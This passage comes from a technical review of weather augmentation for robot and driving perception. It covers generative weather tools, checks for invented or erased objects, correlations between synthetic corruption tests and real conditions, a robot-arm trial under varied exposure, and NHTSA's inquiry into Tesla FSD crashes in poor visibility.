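| AutoWeather4D | 62.52 | 24.09 | 39.73 |

With AutoWeather4D, mIoU on ACDC rose to 49.81, a relative gain of 1.24%, or about 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues call the mIoU gains marginal and say HRDA was already close to the limit of what it could learn without training on the test conditions. However, the Bosch network reached 75 on ACDC before it had trained on any bad weather, so a score near 50 leaves plenty of room for improvement.

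The table has no row for ordinary augmentation, which worked as well as generated images in bad weather in the Bosch study. If the network in the first row didn't train on the Waymo frames, part of the gain may also come from the extra streets. AutoWeather4D leads Cosmos by about 0.2 points on each measure, too little to show that its physical formulas made a difference to training.

Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, trained a model to add bad weather to clear video, using real footage instead of simulated weather. No camera has recorded the same traffic in both sunshine and snow, so they made artificial clear versions of 7,000 real bad-weather videos. An image editor removed the weather from the first frame of each video, and a Cosmos model extended the clear look to the other frames. The researchers then trained another Cosmos model to turn the clear versions back into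 the real videos. Most of the mistakes are therefore in the model's input, and the weather it learns to produce is real.

Artificial clear videos lack the glare and motion blur of real ones, and the model at first treated sun glare as a sign of precipitation. To correct this, Ning and colleagues first trained the model to convert bad weather into clear weather, with real clear videos as the target. They then used its more realistic clear videos as new inputs for the original task. The finished model produces tyre spray, wiper movements and reflections on wet roads.

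A vision-language model (an AI model that can interpret images and text) rated the realism of the bad weather RealWeather added to 100 clear videos at 4.99 out of 5. The Cosmos model that Ning and colleagues used for comparison got 4.16. Cosmos preserved the scene's structure better by one measure, with a distance from the original of 0.02 against RealWeather's 0.04, but edits that add little weather also score well on this measure. Ning and colleagues evaluated only the videos, not a network trained on them, so RealWeather can't be ranked against AutoWeather4D as a source of training images, and there is no evidence yet that its tyre spray helps a detector.

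### Snow on tracks, drones and building sites

Off-road robots have even fewer photographs of bad weather to learn from. Mortimer and Maehlisch propose painting snow onto the ground in images from the off-road GOOSE dataset, but they have not yet reported test results. They use the dataset's label maps to restrict Stable Diffusion 2, a general image generator, to chosen ground surfaces, so the trees, people and sky stay as the camera recorded them. About 20 denoising steps are enough, although a small batch of images can take up to a minute on a workstation graphics card.

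Barbato, Caligiuri and Zanuttigh (2025) built *FlyAwareV2*, a drone dataset of 288,000 simulated images and 2,000 real ones. Flying a drone in heavy rain or dense fog is impractical, so they altered clear photographs. They added fog with a physical formula that uses estimated depth, and rain and night with an image translation network, but included no snow. They avoided ordinary diffusion models because these often change the structure of the scene.

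Barbato and colleagues trained a small segmentation network on simulated images and tested it on photographs. The table gives its mIoU over five broad classes.

| Simulated training images | Day | Night | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day only | 48.7 | 21.3 | 37.6 | 12.9 |
| All four conditions | 49.7 | 23.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 |

The 25-point gain in fog comes from a test on 200 labelled photographs of clear days, to which the researchers added fog, rain and darkness themselves. The network was trained in one simulator and coped with weather from a different program, which is more than most laboratory tests show. But the test doesn't measure how the network would perform in real fog, where a gain this large would be remarkable.

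*A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (September 2026) describes 34,199 images made from 3,109 photographs of building sites. For rain and snow, a diffusion model first changes the sky, the light and the surfaces, and a particle program then draws streaks or flakes at three distances. The paper compares the images with photographs of real weather but doesn't report training a network on them.

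Of these methods, only the Bosch pipeline, AutoWeather4D and Cosmos, which was tested alongside AutoWeather4D, have published scores for a network trained on their images and tested in real bad weather or darkness. All the scores come from city driving, with none from drones, building sites or off-road tracks.

### Invented and erased objects

Generative models fail differently from simple filters. Ruck and colleagues used two filter libraries and four general image editors to add fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 clear ACDC photographs. Three vision-language models compared each result with the original and accepted it only if the weather looked convincing and the scene was otherwise unchanged. Another set of AI models sorted the reasons for rejection. Unrealistic appearance was the only reason for 97.5% of rejections for the filter library imgaug. Changes to the scene were the only reason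 for 74% of rejections for OpenAI's editor and 67% for Alibaba's Qwen, the most successful editor.

Few of Qwen's images were rejected, so rejections for changes to the scene alone make up only about 3.5% of the judgments of its images, compared with about 10% for OpenAI's editor. Even at the lower rate, a training set of 10,000 pictures would include several hundred with something added, moved or missing.

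A generator can add or erase objects when it changes the weather in an image. If it adds a pedestrian without a bounding box, the detector learns to treat similar people as background. If it erases a car but the box remains, the detector learns to report a car on an empty road. In both cases the original labels no longer match the image, even though the weather may look realistic. Erased objects can be hard to notice in snow scenes, because real snow also hides things.

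Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Even when it repaints only the ground, the generator that Mortimer and Maehlisch use can add people, bushes and boulders. They therefore make several versions of each picture. Their filter network, X-Decoder, can segment objects named in words, and the program keeps the obstacle-free version in which it finds the most snow in the right place. This probably favours snow that existing networks already recognise, which is the least useful kind for training.
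- The construction-site dataset relies on a similarity check. The network DINOv3 summarises the original and the altered image as lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists must be at least 0.85. All eight of the tested versions of a scene have to pass, which left 3,109 scenes. A threshold of 0.70 would have kept 9,827, and 0.90 only 688. A worker who covers a few hundred pixels may vanish without changing the summary much, while heavy but correct weather may fail. The designers exempted heavy rain and both kinds of night-time precipitation from the check.
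- Ning and colleagues build the check into training. SAM3, a segmentation network, marks the lane lines, pedestrians and vehicles in the input video and in the output, and the generator earns a higher reward the more the two sets of marks overlap. This raised the average IoU between them from 0.54 to 0.69. Real weather hides some objects and would lower the reward unfairly, so the researchers calculate it on videos generated without a weather prompt. The generator therefore gets no direct reward for keeping a pedestrian visible while it adds snow. The improvement is also less impressive because the score uses the same measure as the reward.

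The Bosch study gives the clearest sign that unreliable generated images can hurt performance. Training EVA-02 on simulated frames gave an AP of 29.89, and adding ALDM's images lowered it to 20.61. With images from ControlNet, which the researchers describe as more conservative, it was 29.46. The paper's text says these images had not gone through the blending step, but its table lists them as blended. If the text is right, the nine-point drop shows how much harm unblended diffusion images can do, but if the table is right, the drop happened despite blending.

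None of these checks covers everything. A filter for invented obstacles doesn't detect erased ones, and SAM3's three categories leave out traffic lights and animals. For robots that have to avoid people, it would be sensible to also compare a detector's boxes before and after the alteration and have a person check the images where they differ. Some differences are correct in thick fog, which can hide objects, and masking a hidden object would be better than discarding the image.

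### Realism scores and training value

Most of these papers measure realism, which takes much less work than training a network on each set of images. In the study by Ruck and colleagues, the judges accepted 94.8% of Qwen's images and 26.3% of those from imgaug, the better of the two filter libraries. The difference was smallest for fog, where the judges accepted more than 60% of the images from each library. For snow, they accepted only 3.3% of the images from the other library, albumentations. They accepted 93.3% of the real ACDC photographs of rain and 91.7% of those of snow.

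The scores depend heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 44% of the altered pictures, while the other two judges accepted 72% and 76%. OpenAI's editor ranked above Qwen on a separate measure, the distance from real photographs in the features of the network CLIP. Ruck and colleagues trust the scores for ranking methods but not as absolute measures of quality. They also warn that a generator may score well by exaggerating the weather, since light rain in a real photograph is easy to miss.

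Some evidence suggests that realism matters for training. Ruck and colleagues cite work by Rothmeier and colleagues in which street scenes from the image generator Midjourney improved detection in real bad weather, while simple overlays had little effect or made detection worse. The less realistic simulation also gave the lower score in the rain tests by Tijink and colleagues.

In other tests, though, more realistic images did not train better networks. The Bosch team's snow filter came partly from albumentations, whose snow the judges almost always rejected. Networks trained with that filter still segmented real snow scenes about as well as those trained on the generated images (77.79 against 77.85). Adding a diffusion model to make the simulator's pictures more realistic lowered the detection score. In a study with 12 human raters, AutoWeather4D won 83% of its comparisons and Cosmos won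 58%, but the networks trained on their images scored almost the same.

One reason may be that different flaws affect people and networks. Raters object to snowflakes that look pasted on, but a network can learn to ignore them. A score for the whole image barely changes when a pedestrian is missing, though this matters a great deal for training. A generator that always produces the same realistic snowfall also offers less variety than a crude filter with random settings, and in the laboratory tests variety predicted robustness better than realism did.

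These comparisons are indirect because each also varies something other than realism. A direct test would use each of Ruck and colleagues' six methods to alter the same ACDC photographs, then train the same network several times on each set and test it on real bad weather. With only six methods, the rankings by realism and by mIoU would have to agree almost perfectly (a rank correlation of about 0.89) before chance became an unlikely explanation. Training each network again without the images in which a method had added or removed objects would show how much of any difference came from wrong labels.

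## Comparisons of many models on synthetic and real conditions

Labelling photographs of real bad weather is slow, so engineers would save a lot of work if a network's score on synthetic corruptions predicted its score outdoors. Researchers can check this by testing many existing networks on both kinds of image. In the largest such comparison, of image classifiers, robustness to corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs. In a smaller one, of segmentation networks, scores on corrupted images predicted scores in real weather fairly well. These results appear to conflict partly because only the classifier comparison controlled for accuracy on clean images.

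### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions. The classifiers include 78 with ordinary training, 86 that used a method to improve robustness, such as AugMix or adversarial training, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set.

Suppose one network's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a new set of images, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The 90% network is still slightly more accurate on the new images, but it has lost 14 points and the other only 5. As with the mean corruption error, a good score on new images may reflect nothing more than high clean accuracy. Effective robustness corrects for this:

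ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new images, and β is the acc₂ that an ordinary network with the same acc₁ would have. Taori and colleagues found β by converting each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)) and fitting a straight line to the results of the ordinary networks. The conversion stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. If the line predicts an acc₂ of 60% for an acc₁ of 80%, and 77% for an acc₁ of 90%, the two networks in the example have a ρ of +15 and −1 points.

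A change in training can also raise ρ just by lowering clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore calculate relative robustness as well, τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f is the original network and f′ is the network after the change. A useful change makes both ρ and τ positive, which adversarial training often fails to do. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which scores a network by its worst answer among nearly identical neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy there by 8.5 points on average.

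### New photographs and video frames

The natural test sets in this comparison contain only unaltered images. ImageNetV2 was built by repeating the procedure that produced ImageNet's original test photographs. ObjectNet shows objects at odd angles and against varied backgrounds, while ImageNet-Vid and YTBB consist of single frames from videos. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. None of these sets was designed to test models in fog, rain or snow.

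For ordinary networks, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on the first four sets very well, with an r² (the share of variation that the line explains) between 0.83 and 1.00. For the other networks, Taori and colleagues measured the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on real images. It was 0.24 on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 on ObjectNet, but 0.61 and 0.52 on the two sets of video frames.

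The video result is the most relevant to robots, because their cameras record video. Taori and colleagues do not settle on a reason for it. One possibility is that video frames contain some blur and compression damage, although annotators had removed the very blurry ones.

The average over all corruptions also hides large differences. These are the correlations for four corruptions, using the published ImageNet-C images:

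| Corruption | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Vid frames | YTBB frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

Robustness to synthetic fog did not predict robustness on video frames. Even the high correlations for brightness depend partly on file format, because the published images are JPEGs. When Taori and colleagues applied the brightness corruption in memory, without saving the images as JPEGs, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.34 for ImageNetV2 and from 0.48 to 0.11 for ObjectNet.

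Training on larger and more varied collections was the main exception to the weak results on real images. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5. Size alone wasn't enough, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had −0.2. The gains were also small compared with the loss they were meant to prevent. The most accurate network in the comparison lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 expected from its clean accuracy.

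Taori and colleagues looked for the cause by shrinking ImageNet to as little as 1/32 of its pictures or 125 of its classes. Accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change, so the benefit of larger collections may come from their variety rather than the number of pictures. All 204 networks date from 2020 or earlier, before the large web-trained networks that did well on LAION-C's unfamiliar distortions.

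### Networks trained on corruptions

Some of the classifiers were trained on altered images, so the comparison also tests augmentation directly. The table shows versions of ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues trained the networks in the last three rows on corrupted images only, and the row above them is an ordinary network for comparison. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | ρ on ImageNetV2 |
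|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, standard version | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | 0.73 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |
| Ordinary, comparison version | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.36 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | 0.21 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.05 |
| Fog | 71.8 | 37.9 | −0.83 |

The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix was highly accurate on corrupted images, but it did no better on ImageNetV2 than its clean accuracy predicts. ImageNetV2 is a demanding test of augmentation because nothing suggests that its photographs are noisier or blurrier than the original ImageNet ones, so resistance to noise and blur is unlikely to help.

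Training on the fog corruption worsened every measure in the table. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on clean images and by 4.2 points on corrupted images, even though fog was one of the corruptions in that average. Every training image had fog added, so mixing in clear images might have reduced the losses.

The same kind of training did help on YTBB, whose frames come from YouTube videos. ResNet-50's accuracy there rose by 6.3 points with training on JPEG compression, 4.0 with Gaussian noise and 5.0 with the mixture of four corruptions. Effective robustness was 5.4, 3.6 and 4.8 points, respectively. Training with these simple filters thus improved accuracy on unaltered images, but the same networks did not improve consistently on the other natural sets. Clean accuracy also predicts results less well on YTBB than on the other sets, partly because YTBB's categories match ImageNet's poorly.

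### DeepAugment on paintings and sculptures

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020), which introduced DeepAugment, reports more favourable results for augmentation. The paper's test set, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and DeepAugment improved accuracy on them. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their comparison and confirmed the benefit. With DeepAugment and AugMix together, effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 10.2 points for ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network. DeepAugment gave no such benefit on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

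Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R among networks with augmentation or a modified design, excluding adversarially trained ones. The correlation was only 0.35 across all the networks with special training.

A painting changes an object's texture and colours but usually keeps its shape. DeepAugment alters photographs in a similar way, so the result fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that resemblance to the test matters. DeepAugment may still not be the best choice, even for paintings. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and was 5.7 points more accurate there than the same network without adversarial training. Some networks trained on web pictures did better still, but their training pictures may have included paintings.

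### Choosing more predictive corruptions

If some corruptions predict real results better than others, researchers could build a better test from them. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, began with 40 corruptions and measured how far training on one protects against another. Let G(a→b) be the increase, after training on corruption a, in the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps under corruption b. The overlap between a and b is then

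O(a, b) = ½ · [G(a→b)/G(b→b) + G(b→a)/G(a→a)]

with negative results set to zero. Suppose training on noise raises the share kept under blur by 0.10, and training on blur itself raises it by 0.40. The first fraction is 0.25. If training on blur raises the share kept under noise by 0.15, and training on noise raises it by 0.50, the other fraction is 0.30. The overlap is their average, 0.275, so each kind of training gives roughly a quarter of the protection that the other gives.

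A clustering program sorted the 40 corruptions into six groups by their overlaps. Five groups correspond roughly to blur, lighting, fine grain, colour, and changes of position and shape, and the sixth is mixed. When Laugros and colleagues tested 21 other networks, robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if they came from the same group and 0.10 if they came from different groups. A test made only of noise and blur therefore misses most of the ways in which networks' robustness can differ.

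They then assembled thousands of random tests and compared each with five natural sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. The average correlation with the natural sets was 0.668 for tests with six corruptions from only two groups, 0.716 for tests with one corruption from each of the six groups, and 0.748 for tests with three from each. Among tests of twelve corruptions, taking unequal numbers from the groups lowered the correlation from 0.740 to 0.680 in the most uneven tests. ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay stable under slight changes, both averaged 0.702 or less.

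The improvement is modest and doesn't extend to ImageNetV2, where both existing tests predicted results better than the new ones did. None of the five sets was collected to test bad weather, but an engineer can still follow the general advice to cover many kinds of change and weight them equally.

These correlations also look stronger than they are. Laugros and colleagues measure robustness as the points of accuracy a network loses, and state that the networks they compare have similar clean accuracies. But the 21 networks include an ordinary ResNet-18 and a large network trained on Instagram pictures, and Taori and colleagues measured their clean accuracies at 69.8% and 84.2%. Subtracting clean accuracy doesn't remove its effect. On the line in the earlier example, a network with 80% clean accuracy loses 20 points and one with 90% loses 13, although neither has any effective robustness.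 The more accurate network loses less on both synthetic and natural images, so the two losses correlate even if robustness to corruptions is irrelevant.

### Segmentation networks in real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made the comparison most relevant to outdoor robots. They tested segmentation networks in 26 combinations of design and feature-extraction network, all trained on the clear street scenes of Cityscapes. The test images were Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and ACDC's photographs of fog, rain, snow and night. They set every corruption to severity 3 because severity 1 is too weak to separate the networks and severity 5 is too strong.

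The table gives their correlations between synthetic and real mIoU. The last two columns are estimates based on these correlations. One is the 95% confidence range for each correlation, if the 26 combinations count as independent. The other is how often the better of two networks on the synthetic test would also be better in the real condition, if scores follow a normal distribution. The formula is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, and guessing would give 50%.

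| Synthetic test | Real condition | Correlation r | 95% range | Better of two networks identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

The networks share designs and aren't independent, so the true ranges are wider. Even without that widening, the results for fog and brightness are compatible with no relation.

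The figure for brightness is low because the corruption makes images lighter, while night makes them darker. Synthetic fog in ImageNet-C ignores distance, which probably explains part of its poor result. But the frost corruption also ignores distance, and it predicted performance in real fog better. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost, a half-transparent picture laid over the photograph, changes images in moderately the same way as fog. The comparison is weak evidence for this, since 15 corruptions and four real conditions make 60 pairings, and some will correlate highly by chance.

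Synthetic snow was the best predictor, although it looks quite different from the snow in ACDC, where the hardest part is the cover on the ground. A synthetic test can evidently rank networks well without imitating what makes the real condition difficult. In the comparison of classifiers, snow also predicted results on the video frames better than fog did.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions, and that researchers don't need to photograph those conditions to test robustness. Their results for fog and night don't support such a broad conclusion, and elsewhere in the paper they accept that the proxy isn't reliable for every corruption.

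*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a much larger collection of tests covering 76 segmentation networks and 61 detectors, includes the same comparison with ACDC and reaches the same result. It comes from the same research group, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Networks' scores under their worst corruption on Cityscapes were only weakly related to those on ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes, so a ranking may not carry over even from one synthetic test to another. The collection has no photographs of real weather for testing detectors. Most detectors failed almost completely on some of Kar and colleagues' depth-based corruptions, including fog and motion blur. A test limited to the 15 older corruptions would have missed these failures.

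### The effect of clean accuracy

The correlation of 0.759 is compatible with the weak correlations that Taori and colleagues found, because it still includes the effect of clean accuracy. Newer, larger networks tend to score higher on clear streets, on corrupted streets and in real snow. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a strong positive correlation between clean scores and scores under the worst corruption, for both segmentation and detection.

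A partial correlation shows how much this could matter. It measures the relation between two scores that remains among networks with the same clean score:

r(s, w | c) = (r_sw − r_sc · r_wc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_wc²))

where s is the synthetic score, w the score in real weather and c the clean score. Take r_sw = 0.759. If the clean score has a correlation of 0.85 with each of the others, the partial correlation is only 0.13. If it has a correlation of 0.7 with each, the partial correlation is 0.53. Agnihotri and colleagues did not make this correction, so robustness to corruptions could account for most of their result or for very little of it.

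Studies of video have already disagreed in this way. Gu and colleagues (2019) found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour corruptions and stability across video frames. Taori and colleagues corrected for clean accuracy and found correlations between about 0.1 and 0.5. They also used more carefully checked videos, so the correction may not explain the whole difference.

ACDC may still have more in common with synthetic corruptions than ImageNetV2 does. Fog and darkness lower contrast, and drops on a windscreen blur the view, while a new set of ordinary photographs may do neither. Repeating the ACDC comparison with effective robustness would show whether corruptions are more informative about weather than about the shift in ImageNetV2. This would require only the clean mIoU of the same networks.

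### What a correlation between models can be used for

Someone choosing between finished networks doesn't need to control for accuracy on clean images, because a network that does better in snow only because it is more accurate overall is still the better choice for snow. If a fleet operator has ten segmentation networks trained on clear streets and can test only three of them in winter, the synthetic snow test is a sensible way to pick the three. For fog or night, picking by the matching synthetic corruption would be little better than picking at random.

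Only tests in real snow can show whether a network is fit to drive, because the correlation doesn't predict the network's score. If every network lost another 20 points of mIoU in real snow, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same, but all of the networks might be unfit to drive.

A correlation across models is also not a reason to train on the corruptions in the test. For example, Taori and colleagues report results for a network trained on changes in colour saturation. Its accuracy fell by only 1% under that corruption, compared with 12% for an ordinary network, but across video frames it fell by 18%, compared with 19% without the training. Robustness to saturation had been one of the better predictors of results on new photographs, yet training for it improved the score on that corruption and hardly anything else. Once engineers have trained a network on the corruptions in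 a test, its score on that test can't be interpreted in the same way as the scores of the networks in the original comparison.

Testing whether augmentation helps requires comparing the same network with and without it. The useful correlation is between the gain on synthetic images and the gain in real weather, across many augmentations. Agnihotri and colleagues compared networks that differ in design, so their results can't provide this correlation. The studies of simulated weather include a few with-and-without comparisons, and in some of them augmentation reduced performance in real weather. For example, training with added rain streaks and haze made SegFormer worse in real rain.

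## Robots in the field and vehicles in service

A network that scores better on photographs doesn't necessarily make a robot better at its task. On a robot, the network's output changes the steering, which changes what the camera records next. Engineers call this a closed loop, and a test on photographs doesn't have one. To test augmentation in a closed loop, engineers have to run the same robot, or a simulator that redraws the scene as the robot moves, both with a network trained on altered images and with one trained without them.

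### A robot arm in changing light

Davies, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Spatially Visual Perception for End-to-End Robotic Learning*, made this comparison indoors, using an industrial robot arm with one camera in front of it and another on its wrist. People demonstrated each task, and a network learned to turn the camera images into similar movements. One task was to stack three coloured paper cups in a given order. The other two were to pick out a particular cube, small or big, and put it on a plate.

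The researchers varied the camera's exposure instead of the weather, producing images that ranged from nearly dark to very bright. They ran each network 20 to 50 times at each of ten exposure settings and counted a run as a success only if every judge (there were two or three) accepted it.

AugBlender is a version of AugMix that uses only colour operations, such as changing hue, saturation and gamma (a curve that lightens or darkens the mid-tones). These operations leave the objects in place, so the demonstrated movement is still the right label. In about 16% of cases, AugBlender applies the operations one after another without blending in any of the original image, which produces stranger pictures than AugMix does. The table gives success rates in per cent. The basic demonstrations all used an exposure setting of 120.

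| Exposure | Cups, ordinary | Cups, augmented | Small cube, ordinary | Small cube, augmented | Big cube, ordinary | Big cube, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 51 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 | 22 | 65 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 31 | 72 |
| 60 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 73 | 61 | 75 |
| 80 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 92 | 67 | 80 |
| 100 | 97 | 100 | 66 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| 120 | 75 | 66 | 78 | 72 | 59 | 51 |
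| 140 | 40 | 92 | 100 | 80 | 45 | 61 |
| 160 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 38 | 60 |
| 170 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 68 | 32 | 58 |
| Average | 23 | 40 | 43 | 68 | 47 | 66 |

Davies and colleagues give the exposure settings in milliseconds, but a camera taking 30 pictures a second can't expose each one for more than 33 milliseconds, so the real unit is probably smaller.

Augmentation clearly helped in dim light. With the small cube, the ordinary network failed every time at settings from 20 to 80, while the augmented one succeeded in half to nine-tenths of its runs. But at the three brightest settings, where the ordinary network almost always picked up the small cube, the augmented one did so 20 to 25 percentage points less often. Three such drops in a row are unlikely to be chance, even with only 20 runs at each setting. At the training exposure, success was 6 to 9 points lower with augmentation on all three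 tasks, although each of these drops is small enough to be chance.

Recording the demonstrations at real exposures between 50 and 160 gave averages of 15%, 41% and 44%, slightly worse than ordinary training. This is surprising, since networks trained on real photographs of bad weather did better in the tests on ACDC than networks trained on simulated ones. One possible reason is that each recorded demonstration has only one exposure, while augmentation can show the network the same movement under many lighting conditions.

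The best results came from combining augmentation with depth maps, which a large pretrained network estimated from the same camera images. Depth maps alone gave average success rates of 26% for the cups, 72% for the small cube and about 76% for the big one. The combination reached 88%, 82% and 83%. At the darkest setting, the combination stacked the cups in 62% of runs, while either method alone failed every time. The dark images still contained enough information for the task, but the networks using only one method had not learned to use it. A network's failure in near-darkness or thick fog is therefore not enough to prove that the images lack the necessary information.

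This trial supports augmentation for changes of exposure, which a filter can imitate well, but it provides little evidence about weather. The exposure setting stayed the same throughout a run and affected the whole image, while fog hides distant objects more than near ones and can thicken during a run. The arm also stood still between movements, and the only loss from a mistake was a paper cup.

An outdoor version would need about 200 runs with each network to tell a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also have to alternate between the two networks within the same fog bank, or a change in the fog could look like an effect of training. A closed-loop simulator makes many runs easy, but if the same program generates the fog for both training and testing, the result has the same weakness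 as the FogDrive scores.

### How errors cancel or build up

Scores for single images also don't measure whether errors cluster in consecutive frames. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 30% of frames, and the car records ten frames before it has to brake. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If instead the sun shines straight into the lens on 30% of approaches, and the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame on those and in none on the others, the chance is 30%. Per-frame recall is 70% in both cases.

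Sensor noise changes from frame to frame, so its errors tend to cancel when the software combines several frames. Errors from glare, dirt and fog don't cancel, because these conditions last for seconds or minutes. An augmentation that corrects misses in isolated frames could therefore raise average precision (AP) a good deal without preventing many collisions. Another might prevent more collisions but hardly change AP, because it helps only on the few occasions when the camera is blinded as the vehicle approaches an obstacle.

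A robot in fog has some chance to detect an object it first missed, because objects become clearer as it approaches. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a car keeps 5% of its contrast at 100 metres and 22% at 50 metres. The late detection is useful only if the robot is moving slowly enough to respond in time.

Many robots estimate their position by adding up small movements between frames, so errors accumulate. Suppose each 10-centimetre step has an error of 1 millimetre. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 10 centimetres after a kilometre, or 10,000 steps. If every error points the same way, the total is 10 metres. Snow that drifts steadily across the picture could cause this kind of bias, so a network's average error per frame is a poor guide to how far off course the robot will be.

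A robot that learned by imitation has an additional problem, because one mistake can take it somewhere that no demonstration covered. Let ε be the chance of a first mistake at each step and T the number of steps. If the robot recovers at once, it spends about εT steps in error. If it never recovers, a mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps, and the expected total is roughly

εT²/2

as long as εT is small. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and T at 1,000, that is 0.1 steps with recovery and about 50 without. Augmentation that halves ε halves both numbers, but learning to recover would cut the second by a factor of 500. Altering the images doesn't teach recovery, because the demonstrated movements stay the same.

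### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crash records come from real roads and weather, but nobody controls the conditions. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 17 October 2024 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The inquiry covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, and NHTSA described the problem as a failure of the engineering controls "to react appropriately" to poor visibility.

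NHTSA ended this preliminary stage on 18 March 2026 with a document of the same title. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. The system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

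Tesla had developed a "degradation detection system" when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. It reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

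NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on the same day. It now estimated the number of vehicles at 3,203,754, extended its concern to the updated system, and planned to examine six more recent incidents. The agency has to complete this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). The upgrade doesn't mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

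In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the maximum distance at which FSD can detect an object, and the maximum at which it can classify one, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Where conditions vary in severity, Tesla has to give measures such as visibility range or fog density. The detection and classification distances are more useful to a driver than AP or mIoU, because a driver can compare them directly with the car's stopping distance.

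NHTSA also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. The agency requested everything related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", including internal messages and test records. It considers the document particularly relevant to the limits of a system that relies on cameras alone.

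The questions closest to training are about the two versions of the software that judges whether the view is good enough, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, NHTSA asked for the size of the training, validation and test sets and the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in them. It also asked for the numbers of correct and false alarms, the alarm threshold, and ten randomly chosen training examples of every condition that triggers an alarm. NHTSA did not ask how many examples are real and how many simulated, and these questions cover only the failsafe, not the network that detects cars and pedestrians.

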